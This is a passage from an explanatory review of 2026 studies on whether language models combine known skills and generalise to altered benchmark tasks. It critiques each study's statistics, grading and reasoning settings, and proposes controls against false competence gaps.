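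The product of the step scores is only a rough guide, because errors are rarely independent. Suppose that five requests in every hundred involve a city the assistant doesn't know, and that it gets all five steps of those requests wrong and everything else right. Each step then scores 95 per cent, and the whole task should too. If the assistant scored only 85 per cent on whole requests, it would be failing to combine steps it can do separately, even though its score is above the 77 per cent baseline that the product gives. A safer method is to test the parts and the whole on the same requests, multiply the success rates of the steps within each request, and average the results.

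### Checking that the facts are stable

Press's measure also takes a single correct answer as evidence that a model knows a fact. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026; not the Skill-Mix team) instead uses two checks. Its 390 questions draw on 79 dated historical facts, such as the invention of the telephone. First, the model must give consistent, correct answers to four differently worded questions about each fact the full question needs. Second, it must answer each sub-question correctly on its own. The residual failure rate is the share of full questions the model gets wrong among those for which it passes both checks.

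The gates make a moderate difference. They almost completely excluded three base models, which had pretraining but no later fine-tuning. These models stably knew fewer than 15 per cent of the facts, so it would have been a mistake to blame their wrong answers on poor combination. For the other models, using the sub-question gate alone would have raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

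In the main result, three open models with seven to eight billion weights, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepHermes-3, were about equally good on single facts, with 88 to 90 per cent stability. But when they had to say which of two events came first, they failed on 0 of 17, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19 of the questions that passed the gates, or 0, 12 and 47 per cent. These samples are small. If Qwen3 and DeepHermes were equally good, a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times, but the difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 could easily be due to chance. On a larger set of 360 short questions, the failure rates were 0, 11 and 16 per cent, so DeepHermes does seem to have a gap, but it may be much smaller than 47 per cent.

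Failure rose with the number of facts. Of the questions that passed the gates, Qwen2.5 failed 70 per cent of the 53 with four facts, 79 per cent of the 38 with six and 81 per cent of the 37 with eight. Slips in recalling the dates are unlikely to explain rates this high, since a model that recalled each date 95 per cent of the time would get all eight right about two times in three. But putting eight events in order also requires sorting their dates, and the gates check only facts, not whether the model can sort dates it is given. Failure also varied with the kind of question. With four facts, Qwen3 failed five of 13 questions about which events followed a certain event, but 13 of 14 that asked for a full ranking.

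Yu and colleagues also supplied the facts in the prompt, using invented families, places and numbers. They report that Qwen2.5 still failed 89 per cent of the questions whose parts it had answered correctly. The detailed results contradict this figure, which would otherwise be strong evidence. In one group of 33 questions, the model answered 97 per cent of the full questions correctly, which means it made one error, yet it reportedly failed 11 of the 12 whose parts it had answered correctly. Until someone resolves this, it is better to disregard the figure.

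### How much of the gap disappears with room to reason

In all of these results, the instructions limited the models to between one and four sentences of reasoning, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode. With that mode on and up to 16,000 tokens of working text, Qwen3 correctly answered 23 of 32 questions it had previously failed. The recovery rate was 72 per cent with four facts, 70 per cent with six and 75 per cent with eight. The residual failure rate fell to between 19 and 29 per cent and no longer rose with the number of facts. By the standard of fair elicitation, most of the gap came from the limits on reasoning.

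The comparison covered 32 questions, fewer than the 50 or so that Qwen3 had failed at these lengths, presumably because it kept only those whose facts passed the gates in both modes. With extra reasoning, failure fell to 4 per cent on ranking questions but was still 53 per cent on the "which came after" questions, which had looked easier without the extra reasoning.

The wording of the instructions also affected scores. On 122 questions that passed the gates, Qwen2.5 scored 26 per cent when the prompt asked for brief reasoning, 20 per cent when it asked only for an answer and 16 per cent when it was plain text. Much of the drop came from the model declining to answer, which it did 3 per cent of the time with the brief-reasoning prompt and 46 per cent with plain text. It gave the same answer in all three formats to only 24 of the 122 questions.

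The grading inflates the gap too. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers. One of the researchers checked 225 of its decisions and found that it had accepted only 57 per cent of the answers the researcher judged correct. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the usual error rate may be lower, but rejecting correct answers always makes a model look worse. In a separate review of 251 apparent failures on the team's shorter tests, 70 were problems of scoring or format.

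Yu and colleagues also tried to train the gap away. They gave Qwen2.5 reinforcement learning on questions of certain lengths and measured the residual failure rate at every length:

| Number of facts in the training questions | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 (longer training) | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
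| 2, 4, 6 and 8 (longer training) | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Stability on single facts hardly moved, so the improvement did not come from better knowledge. However, the three training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions, the same numbers as the benchmark has at the corresponding lengths. The models may therefore have practised on the test questions, in which case the large gains at trained lengths are weak evidence that they got better at combining facts. The safest numbers are for lengths absent from training, which show a gain of 19 points from four facts to six and of 7 to 9 points when the test went up to eight, so the models' productivity improved only a little.

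### A ladder of help

The sorting problem shows that a tester needs to know which step fails, not just that the model knows the facts. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes OracleLadder, a method for finding the failing step in mathematics problems. A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads a problem and its solution and writes a roadmap of intermediate goals (milestones), each with an answer that a program can check. It also writes a final step that combines the milestones. The tested model never sees this step because its answer would give away the solution.

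One of the problems is to find the law of motion of a point that moves in a straight line with constant acceleration a. The first milestone is to write the equation for the velocity, dv/dt = a. The second is to solve it, which gives v = at + v₀. The final step is to integrate the velocity to get the position, s = ½at² + v₀t + s₀.

The test then goes as follows. The model attempts each milestone alone, eight times. It attempts the whole problem eight times without help, eight times with the roadmap and eight times with the roadmap and the correct milestone answers. A single success in eight counts as solving. Combining the two measurements gives a diagnosis for each problem:

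| Least help with which the model solves the problem | It solves every milestone alone | It fails at least one milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | No gap | No gap |
| Roadmap | Roadmap gap | Missing-milestone gap |
| Roadmap and answers | Milestone-execution gap | Missing-milestone gap |
| Never solves it | Composition gap | Capability gap |

This is a stricter definition than Press's, because a model with a composition gap has failed even when given every intermediate answer. Wang and colleagues also checked that any help came from the roadmap's content and not from a longer prompt. One model solved 96 problems without help, 78 with a roadmap from a different problem, and 96 with general advice to break the problem into steps. It solved 123 with the right roadmap and 140 when the roadmap included answers. With the right roadmap and wrong answers it still solved 119, so most of the roadmap's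 benefit came from knowing which steps to take.

The team tested six models on 354 problems. Two were versions of Qwen3-8B-Base that it had trained further with reinforcement learning, one with rewards only for final answers and the other with rewards for milestones as well.

| Model | Solved without help | Composition gap | Composition gap without flagged grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
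| The same, rewarded for final answers | 29.9% | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| The same, rewarded for milestones too | 27.1% | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 14.7% | 48.3% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |

The composition gap was the largest of the five gaps for every model. The token limit affected the results of some models. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached the limit in more than half of the unaided attempts that the team inspected, and it ranked fifth of six by the number of problems solved with any level of help. It ranked second with the 16,384-token limit used for the table.

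### Where the 33 to 48 per cent comes from

These percentages describe problems that the team chose because they were likely to show a gap. The team started with 2,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and GPT-5.4 produced a valid roadmap for 1,024 of them. The team then kept only the 354 problems that had at least two milestones and that Qwen3-8B-Base failed in all eight attempts, although it had solved each milestone at least once. Selecting problems this way is reasonable for comparing models, but the shares don't estimate how often models fail to combine steps in general.

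Other problem sets gave very different results. The team tested a post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on problems it had failed in MATH500, a standard benchmark, and two years of AIME, an American school competition. The composition gap accounted for none of the 35 MATH500 problems and one of the 38 AIME problems. The roadmaps for these problems had about five milestones instead of two. Given the milestones separately, the model solved only 29 per cent of them on MATH500 and 38 per cent on AIME, so nearly all its unsolved problems counted as capability gaps. Roadmaps still helped. On AIME they raised the number of problems solved from two to 17, while unrelated or general advice raised it only to five. In a small trial on ten programming problems, the model solved every one at least once when it had working helper functions, so there was no composition gap.

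Whether a problem counts as a composition gap also depends partly on who writes the roadmap and how finely they divide the problem. When a second model, Inkling, wrote more detailed roadmaps for 39 of the original problems, gpt-oss-20b passed the milestone test on two of them, down from 35 under the original roadmaps. Twelve of the 39 had been composition gaps, and none of those 12 kept the label. The set of problems the model could solve with help was much more stable, with 83 to 87 per cent agreement in a related comparison.

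Many of the apparent failures are grading errors. In the problem about constant acceleration, the stored reference answer was a corrupted string. After the team repaired the grading, the model solved the problem without help in four of eight attempts. To estimate how common such errors are, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review all the problems in the composition gap. It flagged 22 to 29 per cent as grading errors for each model, and removing these gives the 24 to 37 per cent in the last column of the table. But its reviews were unreliable. On 74 problems that two researchers had also judged, it agreed with them on 51, little better than chance, and it flagged only six of the 20 they considered grading errors, so the corrected range may still contain many errors.

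The two researchers' own audit covered 100 problems that the milestone-trained model never solved:

| Their explanation | Problems |
|---|---|
| The roadmap leaves out a necessary step | 50 |
| The reference answer or the grading is faulty | 26 |
| The model really failed to combine the steps | 18 |
| The problem is beyond the model | 5 |
| A milestone does not make sense on its own | 1 |

They agreed on 67 of the 100 and resolved the rest by choosing faults in the data over failures of the model, so 18 is a cautious figure. The 50 problems with incomplete roadmaps are ambiguous, because finding a missing link between known results is arguably part of combining them. Wang and colleagues put the upper limit at 74.

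The 18 clear cases were less clear than they first appeared. When the team ran the same model on them again, it solved 11 at least once. The team later gave the post-trained Qwen3-8B all the milestone answers and marked its work by hand, and it solved 16. Five of the 18 had defective reference answers. Of the two problems it never solved, one had wrong milestone answers. The other is a real composition gap. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but even when given both answers, it gave the area as 5 or 65/4 every time, when it is 19/4. With the same information, gpt-oss-20b got it right in six of eight attempts. So composition gaps exist, but we can't tell from the audit how common they are.

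### One success in eight attempts

The rule that one success in eight attempts counts as solving a milestone is generous, because it can count a milestone as solved when the model usually gets it wrong. A model that gets a milestone right only 20 per cent of the time will pass it 83 per cent of the time, since the chance of failing all eight attempts is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. With two such milestones, the typical number for this set, it will pass both 69 per cent of the time, although it would get both right in a single attempt only 4 per cent of the time.

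Wang and colleagues report that the models solved 87 to 95 per cent of the milestones, but these figures use the same rule. They checked how requiring more successes changes the results for whole problems, but not for milestones. If a milestone required seven successes in eight attempts, a model with a 20 per cent success rate would pass less than one time in ten thousand, while one with a 95 per cent success rate would pass 94 per cent of the time. A table of composition gaps under that rule would be much more informative.

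Weakness on the milestones can't explain every failure, however, because the highest level of help supplies the milestone answers. A model that fails even with this help has failed at the final step, which nobody tested alone. In the constant-acceleration problem, both milestones concern velocity, and getting from velocity to position takes another integration. A model that couldn't do this integration would appear to have a composition gap when it actually lacked one of the parts. Sun and colleagues' polynomial problems had the same ambiguity. Ana's company can avoid it by testing the last step separately too. It could give the assistant the converted time, the price at that hour and the 200-euro limit, and ask only whether it may book the room.

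The same rule makes the whole problems look harder than they are. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, regardless of the help it gets, will fail all 24 attempts about 29 per cent of the time and so appear unable to solve it. This is probably one reason 11 of the 18 audited problems were classified differently on a second run.

### Do failures come from skills interacting?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that skills which work separately interfere with each other when a task requires several of them. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong model to divide each benchmark question into steps. If the question is what Janet earns from selling eggs, the steps are to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the eggs she has and multiply by the price. The strong model then rewrites the question several times. The first version gives the answer to the first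 step, the second gives the answers to the first two, and so on until only the last step is left. *STaD* measures how much support the model being tested needs by the fewest answers it must be given to solve the question.

One study tested six open models with two to eight billion weights on two benchmarks of school mathematics and one of calculations with dates and times. Models with similar overall scores often needed different kinds of support. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both scored about 32 per cent on the time benchmark. But on questions about finding a meeting time in overlapping schedules, Qwen2.5-3B still failed 23 per cent when shown every step but the last, while Granite failed 8 per cent.

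An and colleagues conclude that failures often arise from interactions between skills, partly because skills that models had mastered fairly well alone became frequent obstacles in full tasks. But the models hadn't mastered these skills well. Depending on the model, accuracy was 42 to 71 per cent on arithmetic with durations, 33 to 70 per cent on converting units of time and 23 to 35 per cent on reading dates written in words. A chain of steps this unreliable will often fail even if the skills don't interfere with each other.

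The independence baseline points the other way. One common type of question on the time benchmark requires two unit conversions, two calculations with durations and an answer in a fixed format. For each model, the table compares the product of its five separate scores with the share of the 61 questions of this type that it solved without support:

| Model | Product of the separate scores | Solved without support |
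|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 13% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 2% | 10% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11% | 21% |

Every model did better on the whole task than its separate scores predict, which is the opposite of what a composition gap would produce. This doesn't prove that the models combine skills well, because the separate scores come from the whole benchmark and not just these 61 questions, and a step taken out of context may be harder to understand or to mark. The team also argues from the finding that revealing two kinds of step to Qwen2.5-7B solved 44 per cent of its failures on some questions, while revealing one kind solved only 22 per cent. That would happen even if the skills did not interact, because revealing more steps leaves fewer to get wrong.

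### Combining scientific fields

Tests can also combine whole fields of knowledge rather than single steps. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,598 multi-turn conversations in which a model has to use knowledge from one to four of 20 scientific fields, such as chemistry together with solid-state physics and a cost estimate. For questions with definite answers, the results below show the share of conversations that reached the benchmark's threshold for success. The average covers six large models, including the two listed under it.

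| Model | One field | Two fields | Three fields | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six large models | 38.7% | 28.1% | 26.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 31.3% | 26.7% | 24.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.6% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 49.4% |

On this measure, most of the drop occurs between one field and two, and the average then stays flat, although Gong and colleagues describe reasoning as collapsing faster as the number of fields grows. Their measures of how well individual answers matched the reference did keep falling. Recall, the share of the reference content that an answer contains, fell from 28.8 to 18.2 per cent.

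The drop from one field to two is not a composition gap in Press's sense, because the comparison doesn't establish that a model which failed a combined conversation could handle each field's share of it. The conversations about two fields contain different questions from those about one, so they may be harder, and the 28.1 per cent has no baseline. The scoring is also open to doubt, because Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, beat GPT-5.2 at every number of fields, by up to 32 points. Mixtral is unlikely to know more science, so the scoring probably rewards some feature of its answers, such as their length or format.

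### Which models the evidence covers

None of these four 2026 studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026. Only XDomainBench tested closed models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family, but it did not measure a composition gap. The other three measured the parts separately but used only open models, most with no more than 20 billion weights. The four studies therefore can't show whether the best current systems have a composition gap, or whether such a gap would matter for agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

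The gap may be smaller in those systems. Qwen3 solved most of the problems it had failed when it could reason at length, and in the OracleLadder tests the smallest gaps were in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two models trained to reason. Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than gpt-oss-20b but has no such training, had one of the two largest gaps. These few models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of training.

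Testing a strong closed model with OracleLadder would not be difficult, because the method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and Wang and colleagues have released their problems and roadmaps. The test should also include newly written problems, because NuminaMath is public and the model may have trained on its solutions. A model that has memorized a solution can solve the whole problem without combining anything, which would make its composition gap look smaller than it is.

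## Altered versions of familiar tasks

Writing new problems is slow, and a new problem may be harder than the one it replaces. Testers can instead alter a familiar public problem by changing its wording, values or rules, as long as they know the correct answer to the altered version. A general method that solves the original should also solve the altered version, whereas a memorised answer usually won't. Because the two versions share most of their content, testers can also compare a model's results on them item by item.

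### Three kinds of change

Suppose that Ana's booking request became famous and that every model trained on it along with its answer, 14:00 to 15:00. A tester could alter it in three ways:

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New words, same meaning | "Find an hour for me and my Toronto colleague, and keep the room to 200 euros" | 14:00 to 15:00 |
| New values, same rules | The colleague starts at 10:00, and the room costs 150 euros an hour until 16:00 | 15:00 to 16:00 |
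| A new rule | For this client meeting, the company wants a room that costs more than 200 euros | Any hour from 15:00 |

Rewording a task is a weak test of memorisation because the memorised answer is still correct, so a model that recognises the request can pass without working anything out. Changing the values makes the memorised answer wrong, but a shortcut may still work. For example, "pick the last cheap hour" gives the right answer to both the original request and the one with new values, and fails only when the company's rule changes.

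In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules, which they called counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base nine, which uses the same column-by-column procedure as base ten but carries at nine instead of ten. In base ten, 45 + 36 is 81. In base nine, 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, so the answer is 82. GPT-4 and other models of the time did clearly worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary ones, but they often did better than chance, so they had probably learned procedures that were partly general.

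Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check whether the models understood the new rule, such as which number follows 8 in base nine. This check is useful because a model that fails it may have misread the instructions. A model that passes could still fail the task itself because base nine is rare, as McCoy and colleagues found with uncommon shift ciphers.

### New numbers in school mathematics

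The best-known test that changes values is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 sets of new questions with different names and numbers. Most of the models tested did worse on the new sets, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models relied on matching patterns. Critics have asked whether the drops in scores were larger than chance would produce.

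Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare each model's 50 scores on the new sets with its score on the original 100 questions. They found a significant difference for nearly all models; the exceptions were Llama3-8B and GPT-4o.

But the score on the original questions is also uncertain. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of such questions, whatever numbers they contain. Its score on any 100 questions will typically be within about 4 points of 80, and its average over 50 such sets within about 0.6 points. If the model scores 82 on the original questions and averages 80 on the new ones, the t-test treats 82 as exact. The 2-point difference then looks significant because it is more than three times the expected error in the average, but it is smaller than the typical 4-point error in the original score.

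Ivanova and colleagues (2025) recommended a two-sample test, which accounts for the uncertainty of both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues discuss their objection in an appendix and answer that extensive statistical testing would add little to the main focus of their paper. This is a weak defence, because the paper's main evidence is differences between scores. A simple check is to see where the original score falls among the 50 new ones. If 15 of the new sets produced an equal or higher score, the difference needs no explanation.

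The fact that many models scored lower on the new versions also adds little evidence, because they all took the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easy numbers, every model will do worse on the new ones. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluates the benchmark with a measure of the total load that a question's numbers place on the model. It concludes that the effect of the new versions was not statistically significant, and that for five models the effect disappeared under every prompt variation tried. The measure is rough, because it ignores fractions, decimals, carrying and how a model splits numbers into tokens. An insignificant result also doesn't prove that there was no effect, since a real fall of 5 points could easily go undetected with only 100 original questions.

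*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* covers open models with fewer than 30 billion weights and leaves out recent ones, because it was mainly meant to reproduce the 2024 study. Neither study therefore shows how the strongest models of late 2026 handle new numbers in these templates. Tests on computer programs provide better evidence for stronger models.

### Predicting a program's output

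It is easy to test a model on a program with new values because the tester can run the program to get the correct answer. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered CruxEval, a benchmark that gives a model a short Python function and an input and asks for the exact output. For example, a function might reverse a list and drop the first item, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. Changing the input to [4, 0, 3, 7] would change the correct output to [3, 0, 4].

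Spiess and colleagues made ten changed inputs for each of 684 programs and ran the programs to record the correct outputs. They kept a separate set of inputs that made a program crash. They then compared the accuracy of 14 models on the original and changed inputs.

They also defined a stricter measure, which they call program-level strict robustness. It is the share of programs for which a model predicts the output correctly on every changed input:

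strict robustness = (1/N) × the sum over all N programs of (c₁ × c₂ × … × c₁₀)

Here c₁ is 1 if the model is right on a program's first changed input and 0 if it is wrong, and so on up to c₁₀. The product is 1 only if all ten predictions are right. Suppose a model is tested on three programs and gets all ten inputs right on two programs and nine on the third. Its ordinary accuracy is 29 out of 30, or 97 per cent, but its strict robustness is two out of three, or 67 per cent.

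The last column of the table shows the strict robustness we would expect if a model's errors were spread at random over all the changed inputs. This expected value is the accuracy on changed inputs raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Original inputs | Changed inputs | Strict robustness | Expected with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 71% |
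| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 10% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 64.9% | 62.9% | 29.7% | 1% |

GPT-5.2's score fell by almost 20 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. The 11 open models lost about 1 point on average, though their scores were much lower to begin with. Comparing GPT-5.2's 99 per cent on the original inputs with its 56 per cent strict robustness, as Spiess and colleagues do, overstates the effect of the change. A single error in ten predictions counts as a failure under strict robustness, so it is lower than accuracy for any model that makes scattered errors. GPT-5 Nano got nearly 97 per cent of the changed inputs right but scored 83 per cent on strict robustness.

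The measure is more useful for showing where the errors are. GPT-5.2 got all ten inputs right in 56 per cent of programs. Randomly spread errors would have produced only 10 per cent, so its errors are concentrated in certain programs. In the 44 per cent of programs where it made any mistake, it got on average nearly five of the ten inputs wrong.

In a second experiment, Spiess and colleagues kept the inputs the same and rewrote the programs without changing what they did. They swapped operands, turned "for" loops into "while" loops and inserted code that has no effect. Separately, they gave the variables common but irrelevant names. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2 per cent to 76.4 per cent on the rewritten programs and 75.8 per cent on those with renamed variables. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 99.2 per cent to 95.8 and 98.4 per cent respectively, and GPT-5 Nano's from 97.2 per cent to 87.9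 and 93.9 per cent. Even models that did well on new inputs lost some accuracy when the code looked different.

### How much GPT-5.2 reasoned

Spiess and colleagues used the default settings of the commercial models because developers often leave these unchanged. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, explains that a setting called reasoning effort controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds. The guide and the model's reference page, *GPT-5.2*, both list the default as "none", the lowest level. GPT-5.2 therefore almost certainly did no separate reasoning in these tests.

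GPT-5.2 also could not easily reason in its answer, because the benchmark's prompt prohibited extra output. It had to predict a program's result without writing down intermediate values. OpenAI instead recommends asking the model to think or outline its steps first when the reasoning effort is "none".

This may also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat the flagship. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust. But OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* gives "medium" as the default reasoning effort for the earlier model family, so GPT-5 Nano probably reasoned before it answered. That explanation is simpler, though the experiment tested neither.

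The settings can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 scored 99.1 per cent on the original inputs with the same settings, so those inputs must have been easier for it. Memorisation is an obvious candidate, since CruxEval came out in 2024, before GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff, which OpenAI gives as 31 August 2025.

Another result in the paper supports this. Spiess and colleagues kept the programs and inputs the same but tried a prompt that told the models to track the types of all variables and to consider errors that might stop the program. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 76.2 per cent on the original inputs but only from 79.6 to 76.0 per cent on the changed inputs, leaving almost no gap between the two.

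If GPT-5.2 had worked out the answers to the original items, a reminder about types should not have lowered its score by 23 points. It may have been partly recalling the answers, and the new prompt may have disturbed the familiar text that triggered the recall. The new prompt may also have confused the model. Spiess and colleagues found that it now wrongly predicted an error in about 4 per cent of the cases it had previously got right, which explains only a small part of the fall. An unnoticed difference between the runs could also have inflated the first score. None of these explanations is proven, but GPT-5.2 scored between about 76 and 80 per cent under all the altered conditions, so the original 99 per cent needs explaining rather than the lower scores.

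The study therefore shows that GPT-5.2 was unreliable at this task in its default configuration, with reasoning effort set to "none", but not that it lacked the ability to do the task. A fair test of that ability would include running both sets of inputs at medium or high effort, and the paper reports no such run. If accuracy on the changed inputs then rose to about 99 per cent, the failures would be due to the setting. According to OpenAI, the later models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to "medium".

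Instructions more clearly caused the failures on inputs that crashed a program. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error for only 14.8 per cent of these inputs, and Gemini 3 Pro for 48.6 per cent. The original prompt contained instructions to give a literal value and did not mention errors, so the models had no way to write the correct answer. When the prompt included a note that a program might raise an error, with an example, the scores rose to 80.6 and 98.2 per cent. This help seems fair because the model learns what form an answer may take but not which programs crash.

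### New names and new wording

In other studies, a change in wording made little difference. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested AI agents on security puzzles in which the agent analyses a compiled program to find a hidden string called a flag. They used 27 puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 61 harder ones from a collection called NYU-CTF. They took the puzzles that each of three models had solved, gave them new names or reworded their descriptions by hand, and ran the models again:

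| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, reworded | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

The loss on picoCTF was at most 5 points, or about one puzzle. The losses on NYU-CTF were larger, up to 30 points, but they probably overstate the effect of the changes. Each score comes from a single attempt per puzzle, and the comparison includes only puzzles the model solved the first time, some of which it will have solved by luck.

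Suppose a model always solves ten puzzles and solves another ten half the time. On the first run, it will solve about 15. If it attempts the same 15 again, unchanged, it will solve about 12.5 of them, or 83 per cent, a drop of 17 points due to chance alone. This effect should be larger on the harder NYU-CTF puzzles, where the three models originally solved 28 to 48 per cent, than on picoCTF, where they solved 82 to 93 per cent. Benkraouda and colleagues report no repeat run of the unchanged puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the new names and descriptions.

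The models may have memorised some picoCTF puzzles even though rewording them lowered performance only slightly. When Benkraouda and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the descriptions without the program files, it produced the complete flag for two of the 27 picoCTF puzzles (7.4 per cent). None of the models did this for any NYU-CTF puzzle, so the strongest evidence of memorisation comes from the set on which rewording mattered least. Renaming a puzzle doesn't change its program file or flag, so a memorised flag still works.

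Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One version used different words, and the other replaced names with descriptions, so "Lisbon" would become "the capital of Portugal". On average, six models scored 5.1 points lower on the reworded questions and 7.0 points lower on those with descriptions.

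Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the reworded questions, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 per cent on the originals, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so it was probably set up wrongly or its answers were misread. The paper also gives two averages for the loss with descriptions, 7.0 points in its comparison of models and 11.5 in its comparison of subjects, although both use the same questions.

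The version with descriptions also adds a step, because the model has to work out what the description refers to before it can answer. A question about one fact becomes a question about two, so a lower score could reflect a composition gap. The losses were largest in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, where a small change in wording can alter which answer is best. The results are consistent with some reliance on familiar wording, but they are weak evidence of how much.

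Rewording a question can also show that a failure does not depend on one phrasing. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants let stored facts about a user distort answers on unrelated subjects. The median failure rate across 18 models was about 53 per cent, on test cases selected to be challenging. The researchers report that the failures persisted when they paraphrased the users' questions. A tester who finds a failure with one phrasing should try others before calling it a competence gap.

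### Irrelevant text and typing errors

Some alterations add material that the model should ignore. Ana might mention that the company allows 30 euros a head for lunch, which has no bearing on the room. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested how such a passage, called a red herring, affected 38 models' answers to 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each model answered every version of every problem five times.

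Average accuracy on the unaltered problems was 58.7 per cent, and the red herring lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 points. All but one of the models did worse with it, and the largest loss was 27.3 points. Akimitsu detected no difference in the loss between models that reason by default and those that do not. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the loss from the red herring.

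The problems are private and appear in no public source that Akimitsu could find, so memorised answers can't explain the difference. A model can do worse on any altered item because the alteration makes it harder, even if the model never trained on the original. Akimitsu's result is good evidence that models have trouble deciding what is relevant. However, the experiment did not include a version with a neutral passage of the same length, so some of the drop in performance may come from the extra text and not from its misleading content.

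Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for text length in their study of typing errors, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.4 per cent of 500 GSM8K questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.2 per cent when they added neutral words, and to 64.2 per cent when they mistyped letters in one word in ten and matched the length. So adding neutral words alone produced more than half of the loss seen with mistyped letters.

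Typing errors can cause larger losses. With one word in ten mistyped, GPT-5.4's average over four benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent without reasoning and from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent with high reasoning effort. Some of the loss may come from typos that change a question's meaning. Turning 48 into 38, for example, can change the correct answer, and Zhu and colleagues report that numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K.

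These results matter to anyone who deploys a model, because users make typing errors. But reading "Torotno" correctly is a different ability from systematic generalisation, so a tester should report the two results separately. An average would hide which problem the model has.

### Controls for false gaps

Several things can lower a model's score on an altered version even if the model has the ability that the original is supposed to test:

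| What can look like a competence gap | Control |
|---|---|
| The new numbers are harder | Match the two versions on the size of the numbers and the number of steps |
| The new wording is ambiguous | Have several people answer the altered version without seeing the original, and drop items on which they disagree |
| The answer key is wrong | Compute each answer with a program and check a sample by another method |
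| The instructions don't allow the correct answer | State every permitted form of answer, including "there is no solution" |
| The model has too little room to reason | Run both versions at several levels of reasoning effort |
| The original success was lucky | Run the unchanged item again alongside the altered one |

An altered task may use harder numbers, which is easy to overlook because the task looks the same. For example, 20 × 5 and 37 × 48 are both multiplications, but the second has more steps that can go wrong. In the program tests, Spiess and colleagues counted how many decisions a program makes when it runs, such as checking whether to repeat a loop. Across all their models, average accuracy was 59 per cent on runs with at most one decision and 34 per cent on runs with more than 27. Changing an input so that a loop runs longer therefore makes the item harder, even though the program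 is the same. A fair comparison would use original and changed inputs that lead to similar numbers of decisions.

This can't fully explain GPT-5.2's drop, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano each did as well on the changed inputs as on the originals. But it may have contributed, since extra steps should cause the most trouble for a model that has to answer without writing them out.

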